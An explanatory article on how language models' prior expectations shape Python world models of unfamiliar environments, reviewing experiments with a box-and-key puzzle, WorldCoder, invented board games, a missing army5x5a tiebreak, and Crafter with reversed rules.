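# How language models' prior assumptions shape code world models of unfamiliar environments

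## How a language model's expectations enter a world model written as code

A code world model is a computer program, usually in Python, that predicts how an environment responds to actions. The program takes a state and an action and returns the predicted next state, and often also the reward, the legal actions and whether the episode has ended. A large language model writes it. A planner, which is a search algorithm that tries out actions in simulation, then runs the program to choose what to do. The environment can be a board game, a puzzle on a grid, a household robot or a pole balancing on a cart. (The phrase also has an unrelated use. As *Code World Model* (2026) recounts, the FAIR CodeGen team trained a language model on records of running Python code, so that it would learn to simulate code itself.)

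When a language model writes a world model as code, it draws on a description of the environment, recorded observations, or both, and on what it learned in training about games, physics and how programmers usually simulate them. Its prior is what it expects of an environment before seeing any data from it. Many of these expectations are conventions, meaning rules that hold in most environments of a kind, such as that a move into a wall does nothing or that a key opens a door. The prior speeds up learning when the environment follows these conventions, but when the environment breaks them, the language model may write a clear program with wrong rules in it, and nothing in the code distinguishes them from the correct ones.

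### Five boxes and thirteen keys

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, gave language models a puzzle that developmental psychologists had designed for children aged seven to ten. Each of five locked boxes has its own colour and carries copies of one shape: one moon on the red box, two clouds on the pink, four diamonds on the white, three hearts on the purple, and five triangles on the blue. Each of the thirteen keys has a coloured tag that shows either a number or a shape. A box opens with the key whose number equals the count of shapes on it, so the grey key with a 2 opens the pink box. Before anyone tries a key, a teacher on video says that keys open boxes of their own colour, and opens the red box with the red key as proof. The red key works only because it also carries the number 1. The other four boxes do not open with the key of their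 own colour.

The language model had to write a Python function, `predict(key, box)`, that returns true if the key opens the box. After each attempt it saw the outcome and could revise the function. The body of the function changed as follows in one published run with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model (slightly shortened here):

```python
# Trial 1
return key.color == box.color

# Trial 2
if box.shape in {'cloud', 'diamond', 'heart', 'triangle'}:
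    return key.shape == box.shape
return key.color == box.color      # moon box only

# Trial 7
return key.color == box.color

# Trial 10
return key.number is not None and key.number in box.number
```

The white key failed on the white box, so the second program matched shapes and kept colour only for the box with the moon. The heart key then failed on the purple box. The model used four trials to pick up boxes and count their shapes, which it could not see otherwise, but then went back to matching by colour. It reached the number rule on trial 9, after another failure and one more count. Its first test of that rule failed because even the right key sometimes sticks in this version of the puzzle. The model kept the rule, opened the red box on trial 10, and had all five boxes open within 17 trials. The colour rule lasted, in whole or in part, for eight trials. In two other example runs, the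 true rule appeared on trials 14 and 18.

Of the 100 children in the original experiment, 21 began with a key that did not match the colour of the box, whereas the language models always proposed the colour rule first. The other 79 children stayed with colour for one to seven attempts, most often one or two. Sixty-six children opened all five boxes, which a child can do by trying keys until one works. When the experimenters then showed new boxes and asked which key would fit, only 15 children chose by number, while 30 still chose by colour and 28 by shape. The language models also sometimes opened every box without finding the rule, and DeepSeek V3.2 never found it, even in the version where the prompt gave all the counts and no key stuck.

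The shape rule on trial 2 is a better example of a prior than the colour rule, which the prompt teaches. The model proposed the shape rule without being given it, presumably because things with matching pictures often belong together. Qin and colleagues note that the guesses stayed within a narrow range of colour, shape and number. They never saw a plausible but odd rule, such as one that changes after ten attempts, and they describe the prior as "fairly restrictive". They attribute the speed of the solutions to this narrowness. It would probably have made an odd rule very hard to find, though they did not test one. The models may also have seen the puzzle in training, because it comes from a published study. Qin and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that the runs went through wrong guesses first and that weaker models never found the answer.

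### The loop

The Box Task program answers a single yes-or-no question. In the general method, which two groups proposed independently, a language model writes the whole simulator. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that learns while it acts. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, worked from a fixed set of recordings and coined the name "code world model". Both versions follow the same steps.

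1. The language model receives a description and some recorded transitions. A transition is one recorded step: a state, the action taken and the state that followed, here together with the reward. WorldCoder's description can be as bare as "win the game", and its agent takes at least ten actions before any learning begins. Dainese and colleagues supply the environment's documentation and, in most cases, ten recorded episodes of at most 100 steps each, half of them from random play.
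2. The language model writes a program that computes the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over.
3. A replay check runs the program on the recorded transitions and compares its output with what really happened. The share it predicts correctly is its transition accuracy.
4. If the program fails on some transitions, the language model sees those failures next to its own code and writes a corrected version. This is refinement, and it repeats until the program passes or the budget runs out.
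5. A planner searches for good actions inside the program. In WorldCoder the agent then carries them out, and every step adds a transition to the record. If the program cannot explain the new transition, refinement starts again.

The two systems differ mainly in how they decide which program to refine. WorldCoder keeps several drafts and favours those that already explain much of the record and that it has not yet revised often. Dainese and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which spends most of its tries on branches that have scored well while still sampling neglected ones. Each node of the tree is a program, and its score is its transition accuracy. At each step the search asks the language model to write a fresh continuation of a partial program, to improve a program that mispredicts some transition, or to repair one that crashes. (The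 planner in step 5 may use Monte Carlo tree search as well, but there it searches over moves in the game.)

Their accuracy measure needs a little care. For *N* recorded transitions it is

A = (1/N) × Σ ( ⅓·[next state right] + ⅓·[reward right] + ⅓·[end of episode right] )

where each bracket counts 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program that gets every single next state wrong can therefore still score 0.67. Even an honest 0.99 can fall short. On Taxi, a small grid game from their benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's program scored 0.99, and a planner that used it earned 87% of what the same planner earned with the true environment, measured from the level of random play. Dainese and colleagues found that the two figures met only for flawless programs. What a planner really needs is an exact program, one that agrees with the environment on every reachable state and action, and a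 replay check can only cover the states that someone recorded.

One reason to write the world model as code, instead of asking the language model directly what happens next, is speed. Dainese and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds for GPT-4 Turbo to predict one step of the pole-on-a-cart problem and 0.00005 seconds for the program, and none of the direct predictions in their small comparison was accurate. Tang and colleagues have the language model build a simulation instead of simulating the world itself, and ask it only for "fuzzy prior knowledge" of how the world might be and the skill to code and debug. A later survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), adds that code can be verified and run again with identical results, but that each environment needs its own program. The approach is still in use. *Schema* (2026), for instance, leaves the language model itself unchanged and stores everything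 the agent learns as revisions to its program.

WorldCoder also gives early evidence of how much the prior helps. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. With no instruction except to win, the agent wrote a usable world model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Tang and colleagues say that an important reason is "almost surely" that the language model already knew Sokoban. That knowledge was not enough by itself, since a baseline that prompted the language model to reason and then pick each move solved only about 15% of basic levels.

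They then added to each level a pair of teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them. Standard Sokoban has no such gates, yet the agent learned how they work, including the blocking, and used them to solve levels faster. This is good evidence that the agent was not just reciting the rules of Sokoban. It is weaker evidence about environments that contradict the prior, because the gates added a rule without changing the others. Boxes still moved when pushed, for example, as the agent would expect from the standard game.

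### The prior as a probability

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how expectations and evidence should combine. For programs it reads

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

The left side is the probability of a program given the data. P(program) is the prior, and P(data | program) is how well the program predicts the data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, one multiplies these two terms for every candidate program and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

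In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect, the likelihood of the recorded transitions is 1 if the program reproduces all of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose a learner assigns 95% probability to a program in which walls stop the player and 5% to one in which a player who walks into a wall reappears on the far side. Ten recorded moves across open floor leave the odds at 19 to 1, because both programs predict all ten. If one recorded move into a wall then puts the player on the far side, the first program's probability falls to zero, and it would do so from any starting probability below 100%.

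A failed prediction counts less heavily against a program when failures can be random. In the framework of Qin and colleagues, a parameter ρ is the probability that the right key works. If a program predicts that a key will open a box and the box stays shut, the program's weight is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.7, one failure leaves the colour rule with 0.3 of its earlier weight, and three failures leave it with about 0.03. Returning to the colour rule on trial 7 is therefore not absurd in itself, though it looks worse to a reader who assumes that the right key always works. WorldCoder and Dainese and colleagues both assume deterministic environments, where a single failed prediction rules a program out.

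A language model's prior shows up as a tendency to write some programs often and others rarely or never, whereas an ideal learner would consider every program and assign each a probability. The replay check can only reject programs the model has written, so wrong rules can get through when the model doesn't write the correct ones.

### How a wrong rule survives

If a single contradiction is in principle enough to reject a rule, a wrong rule can last only because the data never test it, the language model never proposes the right alternative, or refinement changes a different part of the code.

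In the simplest case, a language model's expectation stays in the program because nothing tested it. One final program that GPT-5.2 wrote for the Box Task uses the number rule for the boxes the model had picked up, but keeps its earlier expectation, the colour rule, for the rest. Dainese and colleagues report something similar on a larger scale. Their programs often mispredicted the states that end an episode, especially those that end it in success, because these are rare in the recordings. Such errors are particularly harmful for planning, because a planner has no target if the program leaves out the final reward.

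Language models fail to propose the right program partly because each attempt is unlikely to produce it and the number of attempts is limited. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing the right program, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Dainese and colleagues allowed 10 calls for GPT-4 Turbo and 50 for Llama 3 on their main benchmark, which at 1% per call would give chances of about 10% and 39%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 attempts. Real attempts are also not independent. Refinement starts from the previous program and tends to keep its interpretation of the game, so when that interpretation is wrong, the true odds are probably worse than the formula gives.

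More attempts help when the model is able to write the right program. Dainese and colleagues tried their method on a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game with a written manual on which item beats which monster. GPT-4 Turbo's program reached an accuracy of 0.71 with 10 calls and 1.00 with 50, at which point the planner did as well as it would have with the real game. But the program gets harder to write as the number of interacting rules grows. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters failed beyond roughly eight interacting rules when it had to write the whole program in one piece.

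In one of its final programs for the Box Task, DeepSeek V3.2 patched its earlier guesses by adding the correct rule, that a key opens a box if their numbers match, without removing the guesses. The program still has rules that the cloud key opens the cloud box, the heart key opens the heart box and so on through a list of shapes, with separate exceptions for the star and arrow keys, which do not open the moon box. GPT-5.2 did a milder version of this in a program that matches numbers where a key has one and colours where it does not. The leftover colour rule wrongly predicts that the blue key with the star opens the blue box, but the numbered keys open all five boxes, so the mistake has little effect and can go uncorrected.

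A patch can pass even a perfect replay check. Suppose the player in the wall example reappears on the far side, but the program predicted that it would stay put. The general repair is to change the rule for walls. An easier one is to hard-code where the player goes when it takes that action from that square. Both reproduce the record, but only the general repair predicts what happens at the next wall. Some evidence suggests that revisions of working code often fail to improve it. In the environments with discrete actions, 45% of the steps that the tree search took with Llama 3 were attempts to improve a running program, but such attempts made up only 17.5% of the steps on the path to the best program. Many of the attempts left the accuracy unchanged, and some lowered it.

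### What comes in from training

An imported rule is a rule in the program that comes from the prior and not from the description or the data. It can be right or wrong. The examples so far belong to several kinds, and it helps to have them side by side:

- The meaning of object names. WorldCoder represents a state as a list of objects, each with a name, and an object with the name `door` also has fields for open and locked. A language model hardly needs to see a key used before it writes that a key unlocks a door. If the same object had the name `item_7`, it would have much less to go on.
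- Mechanics, such as the Sokoban rule that a player can push a box but cannot pull it.
- Edge cases, meaning what happens when an ordinary action meets an obstacle or a limit. A move into a wall does nothing, for instance.
- Goals. WorldCoder requires every program to leave some route to a positive reward, even before the agent has ever received one, so the language model has to invent a reward. If the instruction is to open the door with the key, it might write that touching the key pays. That may be false, but it sends the agent towards the key, and the agent learns something when it gets there.
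- Physical equations and their constants. The pole-on-a-cart problem, CartPole, has a description that mentions a frictionless track and a push to the left or right, and gives no masses, no strength of gravity and no time step. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote gravity as 9.8, the cart's mass as 1.0, the pole's as 0.1 and the time step as 0.02.

The CartPole constants were correct, and the reported accuracy was 1.00 with either model. GPT-4 Turbo's CartPole program includes a comment explaining that the pole length of 0.5 is really half the length, a detail missing from the description. Dainese and colleagues acknowledge that the values resemble those in code available online. Their method did far worse on most continuous-control tasks, where the physics is more complicated.

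A rule is unsupported if no recorded observation bears on it, regardless of where the rule came from. In CartPole, for example, Llama 3's program ends the episode after 500 steps, as the description requires, but no recording runs longer than 100 steps, so no recorded transition could confirm the limit. GPT-4 Turbo's program omits the limit, and the replay check cannot detect this difference. The gravity constant, by contrast, is imported but well supported, because a wrong value would make the predictions wrong for nearly every step.

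| Rule in the program | Where it came from | Does the record bear on it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: gravity is 9.8 | Prior | Yes, at almost every step | Yes |
| CartPole: the episode ends after 500 steps | Description | No | Yes |
| Box Task: the heart key opens the heart box | Prior | Yes, after the failed attempt on trial 2 | No |
| Key and door: touching the key earns a reward | Prior | Not until the agent touches the key | Often not |

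Rules that the recordings don't support can still be correct. In another test on Read to Fight Monsters, Dainese and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the game's manual and recordings of lost games only, so the data never showed the reward for winning. The program it wrote still predicted that reward correctly, because the manual explains how to win, and its predictions were right every time on the original recordings, which included wins. A replay check on the lost games could not have distinguished this program from one with an invented winning condition.

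A rule missing from the description can still end up in the program, because the language model may supply it from its prior or learn it from experience. The description of CartPole omits the masses, and the prior supplied them. The instruction to win at Sokoban didn't explain how the gates behave, and the agent learned this from experience, perhaps with help from the gates' name in the state. This doesn't always work. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) left a rule out of the description and gave the language model example transitions that showed the rule at work. Neither of the two model sizes inferred it from any of the study's datasets, and the paper concludes that the models were translating the rules they had read, not inferring new ones. If the recordings lack the rule as well, which becomes less likely as they grow longer, no learner can recover it from them, and whatever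 the program does in its place is a guess based on the prior.

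## Trike and other board games the model does not know

When a board game is new to a language model but comes with complete written rules, the model can turn the rules into code with little guessing. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how well this works on ten two-player games. Six were known games, such as Connect Four, backgammon and gin rummy. The researchers invented the other four so that their rules and source code could not have been in a model's training data.

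### Four invented games with their rules

The invented games all borrow something from familiar ones:

- Generalised tic-tac-toe has a 6 × 6 board, and four marks in a row win.
- Generalised chess, in a variant with the name army5x5a, has a 5 × 5 board. Each side has a general, infantry and cavalry, and a player wins by capturing the other side's general.
- Quadranto puts two players on a 4 × 4 grid. Each tries to land on the other's square but sees only which quarter of the grid the opponent is in.
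- Hand of War uses 16 cards. Both players choose a card from a hand of three, and the higher card takes both.

Of these games, army5x5a is the most likely to create wrong expectations, because it looks like chess but its pieces move differently. The infantry can move one or two squares forward or one square diagonally forward, much like pawns, but they can also step back. The cavalry can make some of a knight's jumps or move three squares in a straight line. A model that assumed the rules of chess would get many of these moves wrong. However, the game's description says that the pieces do not move as in standard chess, and it lists each piece's permitted moves as pairs of numbers.

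Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs. For each game, it received the rules in English and recordings of five matches between random players. Each recorded transition provided automatic tests of the next state, the rewards and the legal moves, and the model revised the program until it passed every test or the model had used 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues then measured accuracy on 10,000 new transitions from matches in which each side was either a random player or a planner with the true rules. The planner makes the test harder because skilled players reach positions that random players seldom reach.

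| Game | Invented? | Accuracy on the recordings | Accuracy on new games | Average number of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| army5x5a | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 144 |
| Backgammon | No | 1.00 | 0.999 | 16.8 |
| Gin rummy | No | 0.78 | 0.75 | 500 |

Synthesis failed only on gin rummy, which is old and well known. (The paper reports accuracies of 84% and 79% in its text but 78% and 75% in its table.) Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring at the end of a round, where players declare their combinations of cards, add leftover cards to each other's combinations, count what remains and check for a penalty. Gemini needed about five calls to write the code for a chess variant it had never seen, but could not finish the code for gin rummy in 500. When the model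 is given the rules, the length of the procedure seems to matter more than whether the game is familiar.

The programs were also tested in play. A planner ran 1,000 simulations in the program before each move and played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly with the same rules and recordings in its prompt. In generalised tic-tac-toe, the planner won 89 of 100 games when it went first and 93 of 100 when it went second. In army5x5a it won all 200, but Gemini forfeited 189 of those games by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one in time. Players in the arena are not given a list of legal moves, so a program that can list them provides a large advantage regardless of strategy. The planner using the army5x5a program did about as well as one using the true game code, with 67 wins, 60 losses and 73 draws.

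In Hand of War, the planner lost more games than it won, both against Gemini and against a player that picked legal moves at random. The program got 2% of transitions wrong, but that may not be the main cause of the losses. Because the game has hidden cards, the planner also needs a second generated function to guess what the opponent holds, and that function was less accurate than the program.

### Trike without its rules

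These results show little about the prior, because the model was always given the rules. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín also ran the test without them. He used three OpenAI models (the large GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano) and three games: generalised tic-tac-toe and army5x5a, both from Lehrach and colleagues, and Trike, which he added.

Trike is a published board game for two players, who share one neutral pawn. According to Board Game Arena's rules, the first player starts by placing a checker of their colour on any point, with the pawn on top. The second player may then swap sides instead of moving, which discourages an opening that is too strong. On each turn after the opening, a player chooses an empty point that the pawn can reach in a straight line without jumping over a checker, puts a checker of their own colour there, and moves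 the pawn on top of it. The game ends when the pawn cannot move. Each player then scores a point for every checker of their colour next to the pawn or underneath it, and the one underneath always belongs to whoever moved last.

Aguilar Martín first asked the model a five-part question about Trike and allowed it to decline. The model replied to each part that it did not reliably know. He then gave it recorded games, but no rules, and asked for a program. The model wrote complete mechanics for Trike, which failed the replay check in all five runs. He describes the model as having a "wrong prior" for this game, which appears when it must write code but not when someone asks it a question.

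The contrast is plausible because a question can be answered with "I don't know", while a program has to return some next state for every move, and a draft that left the difficult parts blank would fail the check anyway. The rules could also have been in the model's training data. Alek Erickson was discussing his game in the forum thread *Trike* (2020) by August 2020, five years before the end of GPT-5.4's training data. Trike may well have appeared there often enough for the model to form some expectations about the game, but too rarely for them to be correct.

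The evidence that it imported rules from another game is thin, however. The paper does not describe the wrong mechanics. They might have come from a game where each player owns their pieces, or from one where players capture, or the model might have made them up to fit the few moves it had seen. The other two games also make the Trike result harder to interpret. The table gives the number of runs that passed the replay check:

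| Game | His label for the model's prior | Rules given, mini | Rules given, nano | Recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Correct | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| army5x5a | None | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Trike | Wrong | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

When given the rules, even the smallest model wrote Trike correctly every time, so the game is not hard to program. Without the rules, Trike failed just as often as army5x5a, a game of which the model had no detectable knowledge. Lehrach and colleagues published army5x5a in October 2025, after the training data ended. When Aguilar Martín asked about its board, pieces, moves, starting position and winning condition, the model answered "I do not know" each time, though it described a simple poker game correctly in the same session. Trike, for which the model supposedly had a wrong prior, thus gave the same result as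 a game for which it had no prior, so a failed replay check cannot distinguish the two cases. To show that the model had imported rules from another game, someone would have to read the failed Trike programs and recognise that game in them.

Generalised tic-tac-toe passed in two of five runs without the model being given the rules. Aguilar Martín attributes this to recall, which is plausible because crosses and noughts on a grid suggest that a row of them wins, though the model must still guess the row's length. Five runs are too few for a firm comparison, since a method that succeeded 45% of the time would still fail all five in about one case in twenty.

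A flaw in the experiments may also have contributed to the failure. While checking a different experiment, Aguilar Martín found that his prompt showed the model only the first 30 recorded transitions and that the error messages during refinement left out the correct values. The runs without rules probably used the same prompt and messages. If so, the model had very little information from which to infer Trike's rules, and that would be enough to explain its failure without a wrong prior.

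When the model did have the rules, programs that passed the replay check on 40 random games were also right, or almost always right, in the positions that a planner visited. This held in all three games. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. Aguilar Martín compared a program with the true game over all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 possible moves and found no difference that could affect a planner. The same check would take far more computation for Trike, which has more than three million reachable positions even on a small board.

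### A tiebreak missing from the description

He next looked for a case in which a program passes the check and still plays badly. That requires a rule that skilled players trigger often and random players almost never trigger. He tried six rules in Connect Four and army5x5a, and none worked. Every rule that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of the random games. One rule made a 2 × 2 square of a player's own pieces a win at Connect Four. It changed skilled play but decided 38% of random games, so any replay check would have caught a program without it.

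The rule that worked concerns the end of long games. An army5x5a game stops after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, and is then a draw if both generals survive. Aguilar Martín changed this so that the player with more pieces wins. Random players usually capture a general long before the limit, and when they do reach it, they mostly have equal numbers of pieces. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. Skilled players reach the limit much more often. In one comparison, 27.5% of games between planners got there, against 6.7% of random games. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of skilled games that the tiebreak decides at about half, which does not fit with this measurement.)

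The model received the rules of army5x5a without the tiebreak, together with recordings of random games. How often would those recordings fail to show the tiebreak at all? Let r be the probability that it decides a random game. A single game misses the tiebreak with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, two games both miss it with probability (1 − r) × (1 − r), and for N games

P(no recorded game shows the rule) = (1 − r)^N

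With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is 0.9747^40, or about 0.36. More than a third of sets of 40 recordings would therefore not include the tiebreak. It takes 117 games to bring the figure below 5%. With only five recordings, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, a rule this rare would be missing 88% of the time, so their good results depended on descriptions that left out little of importance.

The chance that a set of 40 recordings misses the tiebreak depends heavily on how rarely the tiebreak decides a game, which Aguilar Martín varied by changing the move limit. With a limit of 60 moves, the tiebreak decides 10.7% of random games, and 40 recordings miss it about 1% of the time. With a limit of 140 moves, it decides 0.7% of games, and they miss it 77% of the time.

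If the tiebreak doesn't affect any recorded transition, no learner, whether a person or a language model, can infer it from the recordings. Two programs that differ only in the tiebreak give the same output on every recorded transition, so both pass the replay check. As with the two wall rules earlier, the data leave the odds between them unchanged, and any reason to prefer the program with the tiebreak must come from the description or the prior.

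The model's program here follows the incomplete description it received and adds nothing from another game. In CartPole, by contrast, the language models filled gaps in the description with constants from their prior.

### What the omission costs

Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 mini write 20 programs from the incomplete rules. In ten of the runs, the recordings included a game that the tiebreak decided, and none of those programs passed the replay check. The other ten runs had no such game. Nine of those programs passed even though they handled the tiebreak incorrectly, and one failed because it had errors in the ordinary rules. The formula predicts about seven runs without such a game, so ten is within the range of chance. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed.

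The nine programs that passed then played against a planner with the true game. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored 0.345, while the true game scored 0.499 against itself. Other mistakes in the programs may have contributed to that gap. To measure the effect of the missing tiebreak alone, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that matched the true game in everything else. It scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, compared with 0.495 for the true game over another 2,400, so the missing tiebreak lowered the score by about 0.09. Programs written from the complete rules scored 0.471, so they were also at a slight disadvantage.

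The incomplete program is correct on at least 98% of the positions that its planner visits. It is wrong only at the move limit when one side has more pieces, but those positions decide games. Because the planner scores the limit as a draw, it has no reason to protect a one-piece lead as the limit approaches, or to avoid being one piece behind. Its opponent, which accounts for the tiebreak, can play to have more pieces at the limit.

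### Teaching the rule by example

An obvious remedy is to give the model recordings in which the tiebreak decides the game. Aguilar Martín tried this several ways, each time starting from the incomplete rules. He added games between skilled players. He let the flawed program play, recorded what the true game did in the positions it reached, and repeated this for three rounds. He also collected 54 transitions from real games in which the tiebreak applied, and constructed another 120, nearly all of which showed it deciding the game. As a control, he added the tiebreak to the rules.

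| What the model received in addition | Transitions involving the tiebreak | Transition accuracy | Tiebreak in the program? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 | No | 0.28 |
| Games between skilled players | About 2 | 0.9996 | No | 0.28 |
| Positions from the program's own games | 3 to 11 | 0.994 to 0.997 | No | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Transitions from real games | 54 | 0.959 | No | 0.35 (mini), 0.42 (large) |
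| Constructed transitions | 120 | 0.916 (mini), 0.004 (large) | No | 0.35 (mini), 0.05 (large) |
| The tiebreak in the rules, and constructed transitions | 120 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.53 |

The accuracy column shows that the programs stopped passing as soon as the recordings contained the tiebreak, so recording skilled games is a good way to find out that a rule is missing. This works only if the test requires a perfect score, because 0.9996 is easy to mistake for one. But the failures did not lead the model to the missing rule. With the 54 real examples and 12 rounds of refinement, accuracy stayed at 0.959 and the tiebreak never appeared in the code. Once the rules stated the tiebreak, the model got it right on the first attempt.

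The constructed examples made the large model's program worse. They contained positions that could not arise in a real game, and when the model changed the program to fit them, it broke rules it had already written correctly. This is an extreme version of the patching described earlier.

The win rates deserve little weight because each comes from one run per model and 30 or 40 games. The 95% interval around 0.28 goes from 0.16 to 0.43, which includes most of the other win rates. The more important result is that the tiebreak was missing after every attempt to teach it by example. Aguilar Martín puts the API fees for the whole study at about $2, so more runs of each repair would have been affordable.

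He did run one version of the experiment many times. Two model sizes each wrote 20 programs from each of three starting sets, of 40, 120 and 200 games, with new games added at every refinement. All 120 programs lacked the tiebreak, though some runs drew on as many as 1,400 games. These failures show little about whether the model could have inferred the rule, because these runs had the flaw mentioned above and gave it almost no chance to see the rule. The prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, and the tiebreak cannot apply before the hundredth move, so the prompt never contained an example of it. The error messages might have revealed it, but they broke off after 200 characters and did not give the correct result.

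He corrected the messages and ran 12 more programs, six with each model size. The messages now showed, for example, that player 1 should have won a game that the program had scored as a draw. None of the 12 programs ever included the tiebreak. In nine, the model fixed everything else and stopped at an accuracy of about 0.999, with only the tiebreak transitions wrong. The other three broke down and ended with accuracies between 0.11 and 0.59.

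These 12 runs are the study's best evidence that the model fails to learn the rule even when it can see the data, but the sample is small. If each run had a 22% chance of success, all 12 would still fail about one time in twenty. The paper doesn't report whether the runs with 54 real examples had the same faulty messages.

### Translation or inference

Aguilar Martín sums up his findings as "translation, not inference". Where the recordings lack the rule, no learner could infer it from them. The claim about language models therefore rests on the cases where the recordings did contain the rule. The evidence from those cases is limited, since it comes from one author testing one tiebreak in one game, mostly with GPT-5.4 models. Three runs of Qwen3-Coder-30B and two of Claude Sonnet also failed to produce the tiebreak. He calls the general claim a conjecture and says that stronger models, or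 agents with more tools, might refute it.

One of the Claude Sonnet runs suggests a different explanation. The model looked at the positions its program got wrong and concluded that declaring a draw at the limit "already matched the specification". The incomplete rules it was given seem to have included this draw. If so, they contradicted the recordings, and the model had to choose which to follow. A programmer with no reason to doubt the written rules could reasonably trust them over a handful of odd results. This would also explain why the model repaired everything except the tiebreak. A simple test would be to tell the model that its rules may be incomplete or out of date and see whether it then finds the tiebreak, which is not an unusual rule.

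Other systems have picked up rules that no description contained. WorldCoder's agent learned how the teleportation gates in its altered Sokoban work by using them. Gemini also wrote rules that were missing from its description of Bargaining, one of the known games that Lehrach and colleagues tested. The description contains only general advice about negotiating, such as to open with a low offer and to make concessions in small steps. It does not mention what the players divide or how long they may take. The program Gemini wrote nevertheless has three kinds of items, a limit of ten turns, and a rule that neither player earns anything if they reach the limit. It passed every test on the recordings and was right on 98% of new transitions. Gemini may have worked these rules out from the five recorded games, or it may have remembered them, since code for this game is public.

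The gates are also easier to notice than the tiebreak. A gate has a telling name and moves the player somewhere else at once, and WorldCoder's agent could walk into it again to see what happened. The tiebreak affects only the final score, so to discover it the model has to think of counting each side's pieces after a hundred moves. The study didn't let the model choose which positions to try next. An agent that could set up the same ending with different numbers of pieces might find the rule quickly. ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without any description, depends on this kind of experimenting.

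## Crafter with altered rules: correcting expectations with code

The model had no strong expectation about the tiebreak missing from army5x5a. A stricter test of the prior reverses some rules of a well-known game, so that part of what the model remembers about it is wrong. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the Tang of WorldCoder) built such a test from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. In ordinary Crafter, the player explores a map of 64 × 64 squares, sees only the nearest 7 × 9, and must eat, drink and sleep while zombies and skeletons attack. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table and mining a diamond. GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter.

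Mars can change three groups of rules: terrain (where things are and what happens to a player who walks on them), survival (which creatures attack and what is edible), and task dependency (what mining yields, which tool it takes, and what it costs to build things). Seven fixed worlds combine these changes. The one that changes only task dependency includes these reversals:

| Action | Ordinary Crafter | Task-dependency world |
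|---|---|---|
| Mine a tree | Wood, by hand | Stone, with an iron pickaxe |
| Mine stone | Stone, with a wooden pickaxe | A diamond, by hand |
| Mine a diamond | A diamond, with an iron pickaxe | Coal, by hand |
| Mine grass | A sapling, one time in ten | Wood |
| Place a table | Costs two wood | Costs two diamonds |

A player who trusts the ordinary rules looks for a tree first and gets nothing from it. The quick way to make a table is to dig up two stones by hand, which gives two diamonds. The player also has to make the iron pickaxe before the stone one, reversing the usual order, because stone comes only from trees and trees require an iron pickaxe.

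In the survival world, cows shoot arrows and are inedible, while zombies are harmless and edible. In the world with all three groups of changes, water kills anyone who steps into it and nobody can walk on paths. Tang and colleagues added no new objects, and they used a search program to confirm that a player could still reach every achievement. Skilled Crafter players earned rewards of 16 to 18 after five practice episodes. Each achievement is worth one point, and each health point gained or lost adds or subtracts 0.1.

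### Changed rules and changed maps

The Terrain world alters only the layout. Coal lies near grass, iron lies in sand, and stone surrounds the water. The player therefore starts from different states, but every action has its usual effect. The other six worlds have altered dynamics, meaning that the rule leading from one state to the next is different. An exact program for ordinary Crafter would still be exact in Terrain but would make wrong predictions in the other six worlds, so only altered dynamics can contradict the rules that a language model would write from memory.

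ReAct prompts GPT-4 to reason before it acts. Induction from Reflection (IfR), the method Tang and colleagues propose, also asks GPT-4 to write down the game's rules in English as it plays and includes them in later prompts. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge of any game.

| World | What changed | ReAct | IfR | DreamerV3, trained in that world | DreamerV3, trained in ordinary Crafter |
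|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | Nothing | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | Layout | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Survival | Dynamics | 6.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Task dependency | Dynamics | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | Both | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Terrain and task dependency | Both | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Survival and task dependency | Dynamics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
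| All three | Both | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

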